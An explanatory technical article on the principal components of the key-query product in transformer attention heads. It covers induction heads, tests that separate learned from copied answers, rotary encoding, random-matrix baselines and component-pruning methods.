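# Principal components of the key-query product in transformer attention, and whether an answer is learned or copied

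## How an attention head selects and moves information

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It lets one position in a text draw on information held at earlier positions. A single matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, determines which positions it draws on. Researchers can study what a head responds to by splitting this matrix into principal components with a singular value decomposition. Each component is a pair of directions with a number that gives the strength of their match. Researchers are interested in these components partly because a model's answer can look the same from outside whether training stored it in the weights or the model took it from the prompt.

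### One head, one short prompt

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens, here one per word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position then has its own running vector, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work within one position, while attention layers, each with several heads running in parallel, carry information between positions.

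*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic of a head. Let x be the residual stream at the last position, "is", and let y be the residual stream at that position or any earlier one.

1. The head multiplies x by its query matrix W_Q. The result is the query, a much shorter vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long. This length is the head dimension.
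2. It multiplies each y by its key matrix W_K, which gives every position a key of the same length.
3. The dot product of the query with a key is the raw score for that position. The head divides each score by the square root of the head dimension (by 8, if the dimension is 64).
4. The softmax function exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one.
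5. The head multiplies each y by its value matrix W_V, averages the resulting values using the weights, and multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O. The product is as long as the residual stream, and the attention layer adds it there, at "is".

Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for the other three tokens. Softmax then puts about 78 percent of the weight on "France", 11 percent on "capital" and 4 percent on each of the rest. Adding 5 to every score would leave these weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a score means little in isolation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one limitation of its method, which explains scores. Explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it did not attend to the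 others.

The information the head moves to "is" depends on what the vector at "France" contains by that point. If earlier layers have added facts about the country to that vector, the head can move information that makes "Paris" more probable, even though "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt. So heavy attention to a word in the prompt does not by itself indicate that the answer came from the prompt.

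### Two products, and a limit on their rank

The query matrix has no effect except through its dot products with keys, so the two matrices collapse into one:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T W_K y = x^T M y, where M = W_Q^T W_K.

M is the key-query product, which many papers call the QK matrix. Multiplying the output and value matrices similarly gives W_O W_V, the output-value product or OV matrix. M determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V determines what it writes from there.

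Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the second run does not use M.

The separation also causes a particular kind of error. In a one-layer model, a head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, while its effect on the prediction depends on the earlier token and the predicted one, so no term involves all three. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must therefore also promote "in bay" and "at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

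M is large but constrained. In most of those models the residual stream had 768 dimensions and each head had 64, so M was a 768 by 768 table with almost 590,000 entries, built out of two matrices with about 98,000 between them. Everything M can respond to has to pass through the 64 numbers of a query and the 64 numbers of a key. Written out, with q_i for the i-th row of W_Q and k_i for the i-th row of W_K (both as column vectors),

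M = q_1 k_1^T + q_2 k_2^T + … + q_64 k_64^T.

Each term multiplies the amount of x along one direction by the amount of y along another. A sum of 64 such terms has rank at most 64, so there are at least 704 dimensions of the residual stream in which changing x cannot alter any score. W_O W_V also has rank at most 64, for the same reason. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) states that a head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream.

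However, the individual rows q_i and k_i are not natural units, because we can multiply W_Q by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix and make the compensating change to W_K without changing M or any score. This is a good reason to analyse M itself, using a decomposition that depends only on M.

The head dimension seems to matter in practice. In tests that hide one sentence in a long text, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with wider heads had a larger share of heads that fetched the sentence. These models had fewer heads overall, but the number that fetched the sentence barely changed. Widening a head loosens the limit on both products, so we cannot attribute the result to M specifically.

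Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The query-key product becomes W_Q^T R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has a different M for each distance instead of a single one. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, some query-key interactions changed strongly with distance while others hardly changed.

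### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two types of head matter for copying. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and adds information about it to the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "red cup blue hat red", a previous-token head in an early layer adds to the position of "cup" the information that "red" came just before. At the second "red", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to "cup". Its output-value product then raises the probability of "cup" as the next token. This process requires both heads, in separate layers, so induction heads do not form in models with a single layer. When there is no earlier occurrence, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the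 first token of the text and contribute nothing.

These names describe behaviours, which can span several heads or take up only part of one. The clearest previous-token head in the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied gave only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. They also found one component of the query weights that spanned several heads in the same layer. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated jobs: it joins the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one.

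### Learned and copied answers

A learned output, also called parametric or in-weights, is an answer that comes from associations stored in the weights during training. A copied output, also called contextual or in-context, is an answer taken from the content of the prompt. For example, "Paris" is a learned output when a model gives it as the continuation of "The capital of France is", and "London" is a copied output when the prompt is "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is".

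The second prompt is already a test, since the two sources give different answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used counterfactual prompts of this sort ("The capital of Poland is London") and counted how often models gave the false capital instead of the true one. The count is hard to interpret without a control. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and also asked each one the question without the false statement. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in the set, so they had no stored answer to override when they repeated a false author from the prompt.

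Another approach is to test a model on material that training cannot have covered. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice. Nothing learned in training predicts the order of such a sequence, so a head that raises the probability of the right token on the second pass must be using the first. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a third image to label. The third image always shared a class with one of the first two, and each class kept its label throughout training, so a network could succeed either by memorising labels or by reading them off the sequence. At test time, the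 researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, which made the memorised labels useless.

Experimenters can also remove the context. If the model still gives the answer, its weights were enough to produce it. Singh and colleagues did this by leaving the third image's class and label out of the sequence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) pairs the same kind of test with one on unfamiliar classes whose labels change from sequence to sequence. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares a model's predictions under an empty context with those under a random one; the closer they are, the more the model relies on its weights.

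A passage's influence on a language model's answer is hard to remove completely. *DisentQA* (2022) evaluated question-answering models trained to give one answer from their parameters and another from a passage. The answers meant to come from the parameters still changed with the passage, and they were slightly less accurate with a random passage than with none.

All these tests treat an answer as either learned or copied, but many answers are a mixture of the two. Late in training, the networks of Singh and colleagues had stored which label belonged to each image, but they could express that association only by copying the label from the sequence. They scored close to chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence. When it was present but attached to the wrong image, they chose it 98.7 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Heads in the second layer attended from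 the image to the label it had in training, wherever that label now appeared, and copied it.

Large language models show similar mixtures. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", but this was not plain induction, because the relevant heads were drawn to "Sally" partly by a feature (a direction in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning) for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature only on the key side, the model stopped copying and offered generic aunt names. They also asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options. The model answered "B", a letter from the prompt. The heads that fetched this letter matched a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945, although nothing in the prompt says that 1945 is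 correct. These are case studies of single prompts, but in both the researchers changed the features and saw the answer change.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, tested a related mechanism on a larger scale in Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. When the model is asked to find the fruit in a list, a small set of heads produces queries that represent the category "fruit". The researchers inserted those queries into a prompt that had a different list and asked for something else, such as a vehicle, and the model picked the fruit in 86 percent of cases. Heads found this way worked nearly as well for people's professions (84 percent) but almost never for rhymes (4 percent), so the selection depends on learned meaning. Transplanting the queries had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model then relied more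 on marking items as matches while it processed them.

Attention heads can copy meanings as well as exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens verbatim from heads that copy concepts, and the concept heads matter for translation. A translated word's meaning comes from the prompt but its form comes from training, so neither "learned" nor "copied" describes it well.

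In one of these mixed cases, Luger and colleagues located the learned part within the head. They examined an induction head that, at the end of "gleam" in a poem, attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. The head matches the words by sound, and this matching happens entirely in the key-query product. The output-value product copies the line break just as it would in literal induction.

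The key-query product M contributes to an answer only by setting attention weights, and it supplies none of the content. A head can put the same weight on "France" whether it then retrieves a stored fact or copies a word from the previous sentence. It is therefore unclear how the dominant directions of M could help show where an answer came from.

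## How the principal components are computed and read

The singular value decomposition gives "dominant direction" an exact meaning. For a head with head dimension r, it rewrites the key-query product as a sum of at most r terms, in order of size:

M = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + s_r u_r v_r^T.

The numbers s_i are the singular values, which are never negative. The query directions u_i have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and so do the key directions v_i. With x for the current token and y for an earlier one, as before, the score becomes

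x^T M y = s_1 (x · u_1)(v_1 · y) + … + s_r (x · u_r)(v_r · y).

Each term is the contribution of one principal component. It multiplies the amount of x along the query direction, the amount of y along the key direction, and the strength of the match. The component raises the score when x · u_i and v_i · y have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Reversing both u_i and v_i changes nothing, so neither end of a component is its "positive" end. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the two directions to a key and a lock, since the component adds to the score only when both tokens fit, but this comparison leaves out the signs.

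The previous section wrote M as a sum of products q_i k_i^T, whose directions can overlap, so large terms can partly cancel. The terms of the singular value decomposition cannot cancel. Their squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of M, and keeping only the first k terms gives the rank-k matrix closest to M (the Eckart–Young theorem). Distance here is measured over the entries of M, so every direction of the residual stream has equal weight, including directions that no text ever uses.

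Computing the components does not require the full table of 768 by 768 entries. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, use a shortcut through a matrix of head-dimension size:

1. Factor W_Q^T into Q_q R_q, where the columns of Q_q have length one and are at right angles, and R_q is only r by r. Factor W_K^T into Q_k R_k in the same way.
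2. Multiply the small factors to get C = R_q R_k^T. Then M = Q_q C Q_k^T.
3. Decompose C. Its singular values are those of M, because Q_q and Q_k preserve lengths and angles.
4. Multiply the query directions of C by Q_q and its key directions by Q_k to get the u_i and v_i.

The computation needed for a decomposition grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's side length, so using a side length of 64 instead of 768 reduces the computation for that step by a factor of about 1,700. The *FactoredMatrix* class in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, also computes the decomposition from the two factors.

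### A small component can decide the attention

Take a head with two components,

M = 4 u_1 v_1^T + 1 u_2 v_2^T,

and let the current token be x = u_1 + u_2. One earlier token is v_1 and the other is 5 v_2. The score of the first is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the score of the second is 1 × 1 × 5 = 5. If we leave out the scaling by head dimension, softmax gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The component with a quarter of the strength wins because the input along its key direction is five times as large. A large singular value matters only if the inputs use its directions.

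Adding 10 v_1 to both earlier tokens raises their scores to 44 and 45 but leaves the weights at 0.27 and 0.73. The large component then supplies almost all of both scores, but the head still gives more weight to the token that scores higher on the small component. Ranking components by their share of the raw score can therefore also mislead, because the weights depend on how much each component separates one token's score from the others'.

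*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to single prompts. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, so each score splits further into one term for every pairing of an earlier part with a component of M. The method estimates how much each term contributes to the attention weight after softmax, then removes terms, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. On three tasks in small models, most of the signals it found lay along a single component. An earlier version replaced softmax with a linear stand-in and chose model parts and directions separately, and its circuits were typically two to ten times larger. According to *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), few components should matter when the two tokens contain a single pair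 of matching features and those features line up with one pair of singular vectors.

Singular values can still be informative. Tiwari and colleagues weakened the largest components in the middle layers of three models that describe images, to stop the models from mentioning objects that were not there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, weakening the top three components of each head lowered the hallucination score from 31.4 to 28.6, while weakening three random ones left it at 31.3. In the other two models, the score fell by less than 0.6 points. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the largest components as learned associations that compete with the image. That would bear directly on whether an answer is learned or copied, but the experiment measured only the effect of weakening the components, not what they encode.

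### Four spectra that are easy to confuse

Papers on attention use names like "spectrum" or "principal components" for several different lists of numbers. For a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, these lists differ as follows.

| Quantity | Matrix it comes from | Changes with the text? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of M | M, 768 by 768 | No | Strength of each match between a query direction and a key direction |
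| Eigenvalues of M | M, 768 by 768 | No | How far M maps a direction onto itself |
| Principal components of the activations | Covariance of residual vectors, queries or keys | Yes | Directions along which those vectors vary most |
| Spectrum of the attention pattern | Attention weights, n by n for n tokens | Yes | How the head spreads attention over one text |

An eigenvector e of M satisfies M e = λe, so two tokens that both point along e get a score proportional to λ. Eigenvalues therefore describe whether tokens attend to similar tokens. If M = 4 u v^T and u is at right angles to v, the head has a singular value of 4, but every eigenvalue is zero. Such a head strongly matches two different things. An induction head can work like this, since it matches the current token with information at another position about the preceding token. Eigenvalues can also be negative or complex. *Emergence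 of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a complex pair near 2.3 ± 1.6i in one head of a small trained model and a dominant negative eigenvalue in the other head.

Changing a matrix product from AB to BA preserves its nonzero eigenvalues but generally changes its singular values. Elhage and colleagues published an incorrect diagram because their software used this swap to speed up the calculation of a matrix norm, which depends on singular values. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

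Some researchers split M into a symmetric part, (M + M^T)/2, which scores a pair of tokens the same in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the tokens trade places. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are real, but counting the negative ones does not help characterize a particular head. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, checked 9,512 heads in fourteen models, and in every head exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. The reason can be seen in a single component, s u v^T. If c is the dot product of u and v, its symmetric part has the eigenvalues s(c + 1)/2 and s(c − 1)/2, one positive and one negative unless u and v are parallel. O'Desky proves the balance for almost all weights when the head dimension is at most half the width of the residual stream. An earlier analysis found 33 negative values among the 64 largest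 in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they made the head suppress itself. The number of negative eigenvalues cannot support this, although their sizes relative to the positive ones do vary between heads. The split can still be useful. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Tiwari and colleagues got about two thirds of their improvement by weakening the symmetric part alone, and none from the antisymmetric part.

In statistics, "principal components" usually means components of the data, which here are the activations. These components depend on the text, and a direction in which keys vary a lot may still have no influence on attention. *AttSVD* (2026) presents a method for compressing the keys and values that a model stores while it processes a prompt. It argues that competing methods can use up capacity on directions that no query uses, because they decompose the raw keys. Its own method weights the keys by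 the queries of the same prompt before decomposing them.

The attention pattern is further from M because it is computed by applying softmax to the scores. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the pattern is a triangular matrix, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are the weights each token places on itself. The first of these weights is always 1, since the first token has nothing else to attend to.

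### What the weights determine, and what they leave open

Decomposing W_Q or W_K separately would give numbers with little meaning, because of the compensating changes mentioned earlier. If W_K becomes A W_K and W_Q becomes (A^-1)^T W_Q, for an invertible matrix A, the product is still

W_Q^T A^-1 A W_K = W_Q^T W_K = M.

If A divides by ten, W_K shrinks tenfold and W_Q grows tenfold, so every singular value of W_Q is ten times as large but the scores are the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this also rescales the gradients of the two matrices in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model computes the same function. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that an attention layer's function is preserved only by such changes, the matching ones for the output and value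 matrices, and a reordering of the heads. The theorem covers almost all weights in models without rotary encoding. In those models, M retains everything about W_Q and W_K that can be inferred from the layer's behaviour.

The components of M are still ambiguous in several ways, one of which arises when singular values are equal or nearly equal. If s_1 = s_2 = 4, we can replace u_1 and u_2 with (u_1 + u_2)/√2 and (u_1 − u_2)/√2, do the same to v_1 and v_2, and get exactly the same M. Only the plane spanned by each pair of directions is then well defined. If the values are close but not equal, a small change in M can rotate the directions substantially. With singular values of 4 and 3.9, adding 0.05 (u_1 v_2^T + u_2 v_1^T) to M rotates both pairs by 22.5 degrees, although the change is little more than 1 percent of either value. A researcher who interprets component 17 of a head should therefore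 check the gaps to components 16 and 18, and treat any components with close singular values as a group.

Before decomposing the key-query product, researchers choose whether to fold part of layer normalisation into W_Q and W_K. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention layer: they subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Elhage and colleagues note that the subtraction and the learned weights can be folded in because they are fixed linear operations. Folding them in changes the components. In the worked example, suppose the learned weights multiply the coordinate along v_2 by 5 and leave u_1, u_2 and v_1 alone. The folded matrix then has singular values of 4 and 5, and the order of the components is reversed. Researchers who fold are therefore decomposing a different matrix from those who do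 not. The division by the standard deviation cannot be folded in, because the standard deviation differs from token to token. On the query side, this division scales all of a token's scores by the same factor, and on the key side it can favour one earlier token over another.

Some models also add bias vectors b_Q and b_K to the queries and keys. Multiplying out gives four terms:

(W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K) = x^T M y + (W_Q x) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K y) + b_Q · b_K.

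The second and fourth terms are the same for every earlier token, so softmax removes them. The third is a fixed preference for certain earlier tokens, whatever the current token is, and M does not contain it. Elhage and colleagues mention that one can add a coordinate that always equals one to the residual stream and put the biases in the enlarged matrix, but this changes the decomposition. Franco and colleagues instead leave M unchanged and add a constant vector to each token, chosen so that the unbiased matrices give the right result. The fixed preference is then in the inputs, so the singular values alone do not show it. Their method requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and be numerically well behaved, which they confirmed for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

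Softmax also allows M to have a large component that has no effect on attention. Suppose every token's vector has the same dot product with some fixed vector m. Adding a m^T to M, for any vector a, then changes all the scores from a given token by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, notes this shift and argues that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should keep such components small.

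Many current models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. Each head still has its own M, built from its own W_Q and the shared W_K. The key directions of all heads in a group must lie in the same r-dimensional space, so some of their similarity comes from the architecture and is not evidence that the heads share a function. Because changing W_K affects every head in the group, Tiwari and colleagues left it alone and solved for the smallest change to W_Q that would produce the edited M.

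### Rotary encoding gives each head a family of products

With rotary position encoding (RoPE), a head's product at distance D is

M_D = W_Q^T R_D W_K.

The rotation R_D pairs up the coordinates of the queries and keys and rotates each pair by its own angle, proportional to D. In the original design with a head dimension of 64, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest needs roughly 47,000 tokens for a full turn. If a head uses only the fastest pair, the rotation at a distance of three tokens is 172 degrees, so M_3 is nearly −M_0, and a match that raises the attention score at distance zero lowers it at distance three. If a head uses only the slowest pair, the product stays almost the same over a thousand tokens.

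Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention* that every M_D in this family draws on the same r-dimensional spaces of the residual stream, because the rotation acts on the query and key after W_Q and W_K have produced them. The distance changes which directions in these spaces the head matches with each other, and how strongly.

RoPE also restricts the compensating changes. The matrix A must give the same result whether it acts before or after the rotation, so it can only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, no other compensating change is possible on the query-key side. With a head dimension of 64, A has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also accounts for shared keys, and counts 1,024 undetermined parameters in a layer with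 32 heads of dimension 128 in eight groups, compared with 524,288 without RoPE or sharing.

Most researchers decompose M_0, but its components describe a head incompletely, because two heads can have the same M_0 and behave differently at every other distance. Each pair of query and key coordinates also now has a definite rotation speed, so it makes sense to study unusually large values in particular coordinates (the massive values of a later section).

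Bento measures how much a head's scores can depend on distance. He takes the difference between M_D and M_0 at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, adds up the squared entries of each difference, divides each sum by the same sum for M_0, and averages the results. This average, ρ, is zero if the head's scores cannot depend on distance at any of those distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low ρ tended to behave more like induction heads on repeated random text (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads always fell in the lowest 30 percent by ρ, and in one model in the lowest 7 percent. ρ can be computed from the weights of M without any text, but it is only loosely linked to copying. Bento describes it as a measure of what a head could do, and many heads with low ρ are not induction heads.

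Franco and colleagues handle RoPE by moving the rotations into the token vectors. They multiply each vector by a matrix that depends on the token's position, chosen so that the fixed matrix M_0 gives the correct score. Each head then needs only one decomposition, but the same vector has different dot products with u_i at different positions.

### Weighting components by real inputs

The worked example suggests ranking components by what the inputs do with them, which is the purpose of SVD-Attention, published in October 2026. Sanyal and colleagues run a model on a small set of examples, project the tokens onto the directions of M, and measure how much they vary along each one. The importance of component i is

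I_i = s_i √(variance along u_i × variance along v_i).

They keep the smallest set of components that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 70 percent, and delete the rest without retraining. A component gets a score of zero if its key side is the same for every token, however large its singular value, as with the 10 v_1 added to both tokens above.

The clearest evidence comes from applying both rankings to the same heads. RoBERTa-base, a language model with a head dimension of 64, was tested on finding answers in news articles after components were cut from layers 4 to 7. The intact model scored 70.8 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Cutting by the new score lowered this to 59.8, while cutting by singular value lowered it to 20.7, even though the singular-value rule kept about ten more components per head. In an image classifier, the results of the two rules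 differed by at most 0.74 percentage points. Singular values alone can therefore be a very poor guide to what a head uses, but how poor depends on the model and task.

Sanyal and colleagues also use the method to flag layers with many unused components. In layers 8 to 11 of RoBERTa-base, keeping an average of 29 of the 64 components lowered F1 by 0.16 points on another question-answering set. Llama-2-7B, which uses RoPE, lost 0.65 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after cuts to its flagged layers and 4.45 points after cuts to other layers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 0.536 to 0.495 even when the cuts were to the flagged layers. It is also unclear how far the layers were flagged independently of the results. In one image classifier, the method removed more than three times as much computation from layers 0 to 2 as from the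 flagged layers 6 to 8, and the paper describes the flagged group as the one with the best balance of accuracy and savings. A test on new data is more convincing. With components chosen on one question set, RoBERTa-base scored 56.3 on a different set after cuts to the flagged layers and 25.9 after cuts to layers 4 to 7. The intact model scored 58.0.

The formula's use of query variance is a flaw. If every query in the sample is u_1 + u_2, as in the worked example, the queries don't vary along either direction, so both components get an importance of zero, even though together they produce the weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A constant query can still rank the keys, and a head that always attends to punctuation might work this way. Using the mean square for queries and the variance only for keys would avoid the problem.

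The treatment of RoPE is also approximate. Sanyal and colleagues decompose M_0 and build new query and key matrices from its components. These matrices use new coordinates, but RoPE's rotations are defined in the original ones. Tran and colleagues' result implies that this mismatch generally changes the scores between tokens at different positions, even if no component is deleted. The error bound in Sanyal and colleagues' paper assumes that the rotations act in the original coordinates, which would require projecting W_Q and W_K onto the retained directions instead.

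*A3* (2025) uses a different method for the same goal. It finds the matrix of a given rank that best reproduces a head's raw scores on real inputs, which accounts for all the components together and handles constant queries correctly. But it fits the scores before softmax, so in the worked example it would give high priority to preserving the 40 points that the large component adds to both tokens, even though those points don't affect where the head attends.

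## What the spectra of trained models look like

Even a matrix of random numbers has some singular values larger than others. To tell whether training produced a large component, researchers need to know how large a component can get by chance, which they can calculate using random matrix theory.

### The random baseline

If the entries of a large m × n matrix, with n ≥ m, are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, almost all its singular values lie between σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m). The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution within this band. For a 64 × 768 matrix, the size of W_Q in one GPT-2 head, the band runs from 19.7σ to 35.7σ, so the largest singular value is almost twice the smallest even though no direction is special. Singular values inside the band are called the bulk, and those outside it are called outliers.

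Transformers start training with random weights, so their weight matrices initially follow the law. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, therefore interpret departures from it as signs of learning. Agreement with the law is much weaker evidence that nothing was learned, because a single component added to a square random matrix stays hidden in the bulk, producing no outlier, unless its strength is more than half the upper edge of the band (the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition). Weights that look random can also affect accuracy. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20 percent of singular values from three of its layers clearly lowered its accuracy, while the same cut hardly affected a normally trained network.

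The key-query product M needs its own baseline because multiplying two random matrices widens the spread of singular values. With GPT-2's dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the upper edge for squared singular values at about 1.7 times their average, but for a random product the edge is at about 2.0 times. A researcher who applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to M will therefore find outliers that are due to chance. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* shows that the squared singular values of the attention pattern also deviate from this law.

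### Outliers in trained weights

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a personal blog post marked as a work in progress, compares the spectra of two GPT-2 heads with those of simulated random products. One head's spectrum closely follows the simulation, while in the other, roughly the first four singular values are well above the rest.

The post summarises each spectrum by its participation ratio,

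PR = (s_1² + … + s_r²)² / (s_1⁴ + … + s_r⁴),

which estimates how many components contribute substantially. It equals 64 if all 64 components are equally strong and 1 if a single component has all the strength. A random product of GPT-2's size has a ratio of about 55. Most GPT-2 heads come close to the random value, and the most concentrated heads are in the earliest layers. Larger models have lower ratios, so their heads rely on fewer strong components. These patterns are only illustrative, since the post is unfinished.

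Staats and colleagues studied BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B more systematically, but they decomposed W_Q and W_K separately, with all the heads in a layer stacked. The query, key and value matrices had clear outliers at the upper end of their spectra, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed within the random band.

To test whether the outliers were related to the data, they computed each singular vector's largest overlap with any principal component of the activations entering its weight matrix. Outlying vectors overlapped much more than vectors from the bulk. In one BERT matrix the overlap exceeded 0.5, compared with roughly 0.1 for random directions. Training had therefore strengthened directions along which the activations vary a lot. Removing the largest tenth of the singular values from all the query matrices in Pythia also greatly worsened its predictions, as did removing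 them from all the key matrices.

This is good evidence of learning in W_Q and W_K, but it doesn't give the spectrum of M. A strong direction in W_Q affects the scores only if W_K produces keys that match it, and compensating changes to the two matrices can alter both spectra without changing M.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, studied a matrix closer to M. They trained a 130-million-parameter model and tracked W_Q W_K^T, again with all heads stacked. Each layer settled at 60 to 65 outliers, or five to six per head, which held about 70 percent of the spectrum's total. The largest outlier appeared in a middle layer within the first 5,000 training steps. Their count is not the number of learned components in each head's M, because each entry of W_Q W_K^T is the overlap between one row of W_Q and one row of W_K, often from different heads,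 and because they compared this product with the plain Marchenko–Pastur law.

### Small singular values can matter too

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* emphasises the small end of the spectrum. Some singular values lie below the random band, and their vectors also overlap strongly with the main directions of the activations. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a weak component determined the attention because the input along its key direction was large.

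Most of these small outliers are in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing some of the tenths above it. Llama's key and value matrices also have small outliers, but the outliers in its query matrices are mainly large. Staats and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the shape of the matrices. The random band of a square matrix reaches down to zero, so no singular value can fall below it, while the band of a rectangular matrix starts above zero.

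By this argument, small outliers could also occur in M, because each head's W_Q and W_K are far from square. The blog post reports that the largest squared singular value of M is about four times the smallest in most GPT-2 heads, but millions of times the smallest in some heads of larger models. It leaves open whether these very weak components are numerical artefacts, unused directions or something the model learned. Staats and colleagues did not decompose M, so their results cannot answer this question.

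Small singular values seem to matter most after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on yes/no questions and removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from all its matrices except the embeddings. Removing them before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on these small values. But fine-tuning can also repair damage from an earlier removal, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the information was added by fine-tuning. The experiment also changed attention and feed-forward layers together, so the contribution of attention is unknown.

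### Queries spread out while keys narrow, at least early on

Queries and keys play symmetric roles in M, but training may affect them differently. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained 36 small character-level models with four to eight layers. They measured participation ratios from the activations, so the results describe how many directions the queries and keys of real text occupy. Averaging over random seeds left 54 layer trajectories. The query ratio rose in 49 of them, the key ratio fell in 50, and the gap between them grew in all 54.

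This pattern does not hold throughout the training of larger models. In GPT-2 small, the gap rose sharply in the first few percent of training and then shrank. The gap grew over the whole training run in only one of the six public model series that Gupta and colleagues could fit. They suggest that their small models captured an early phase of training.

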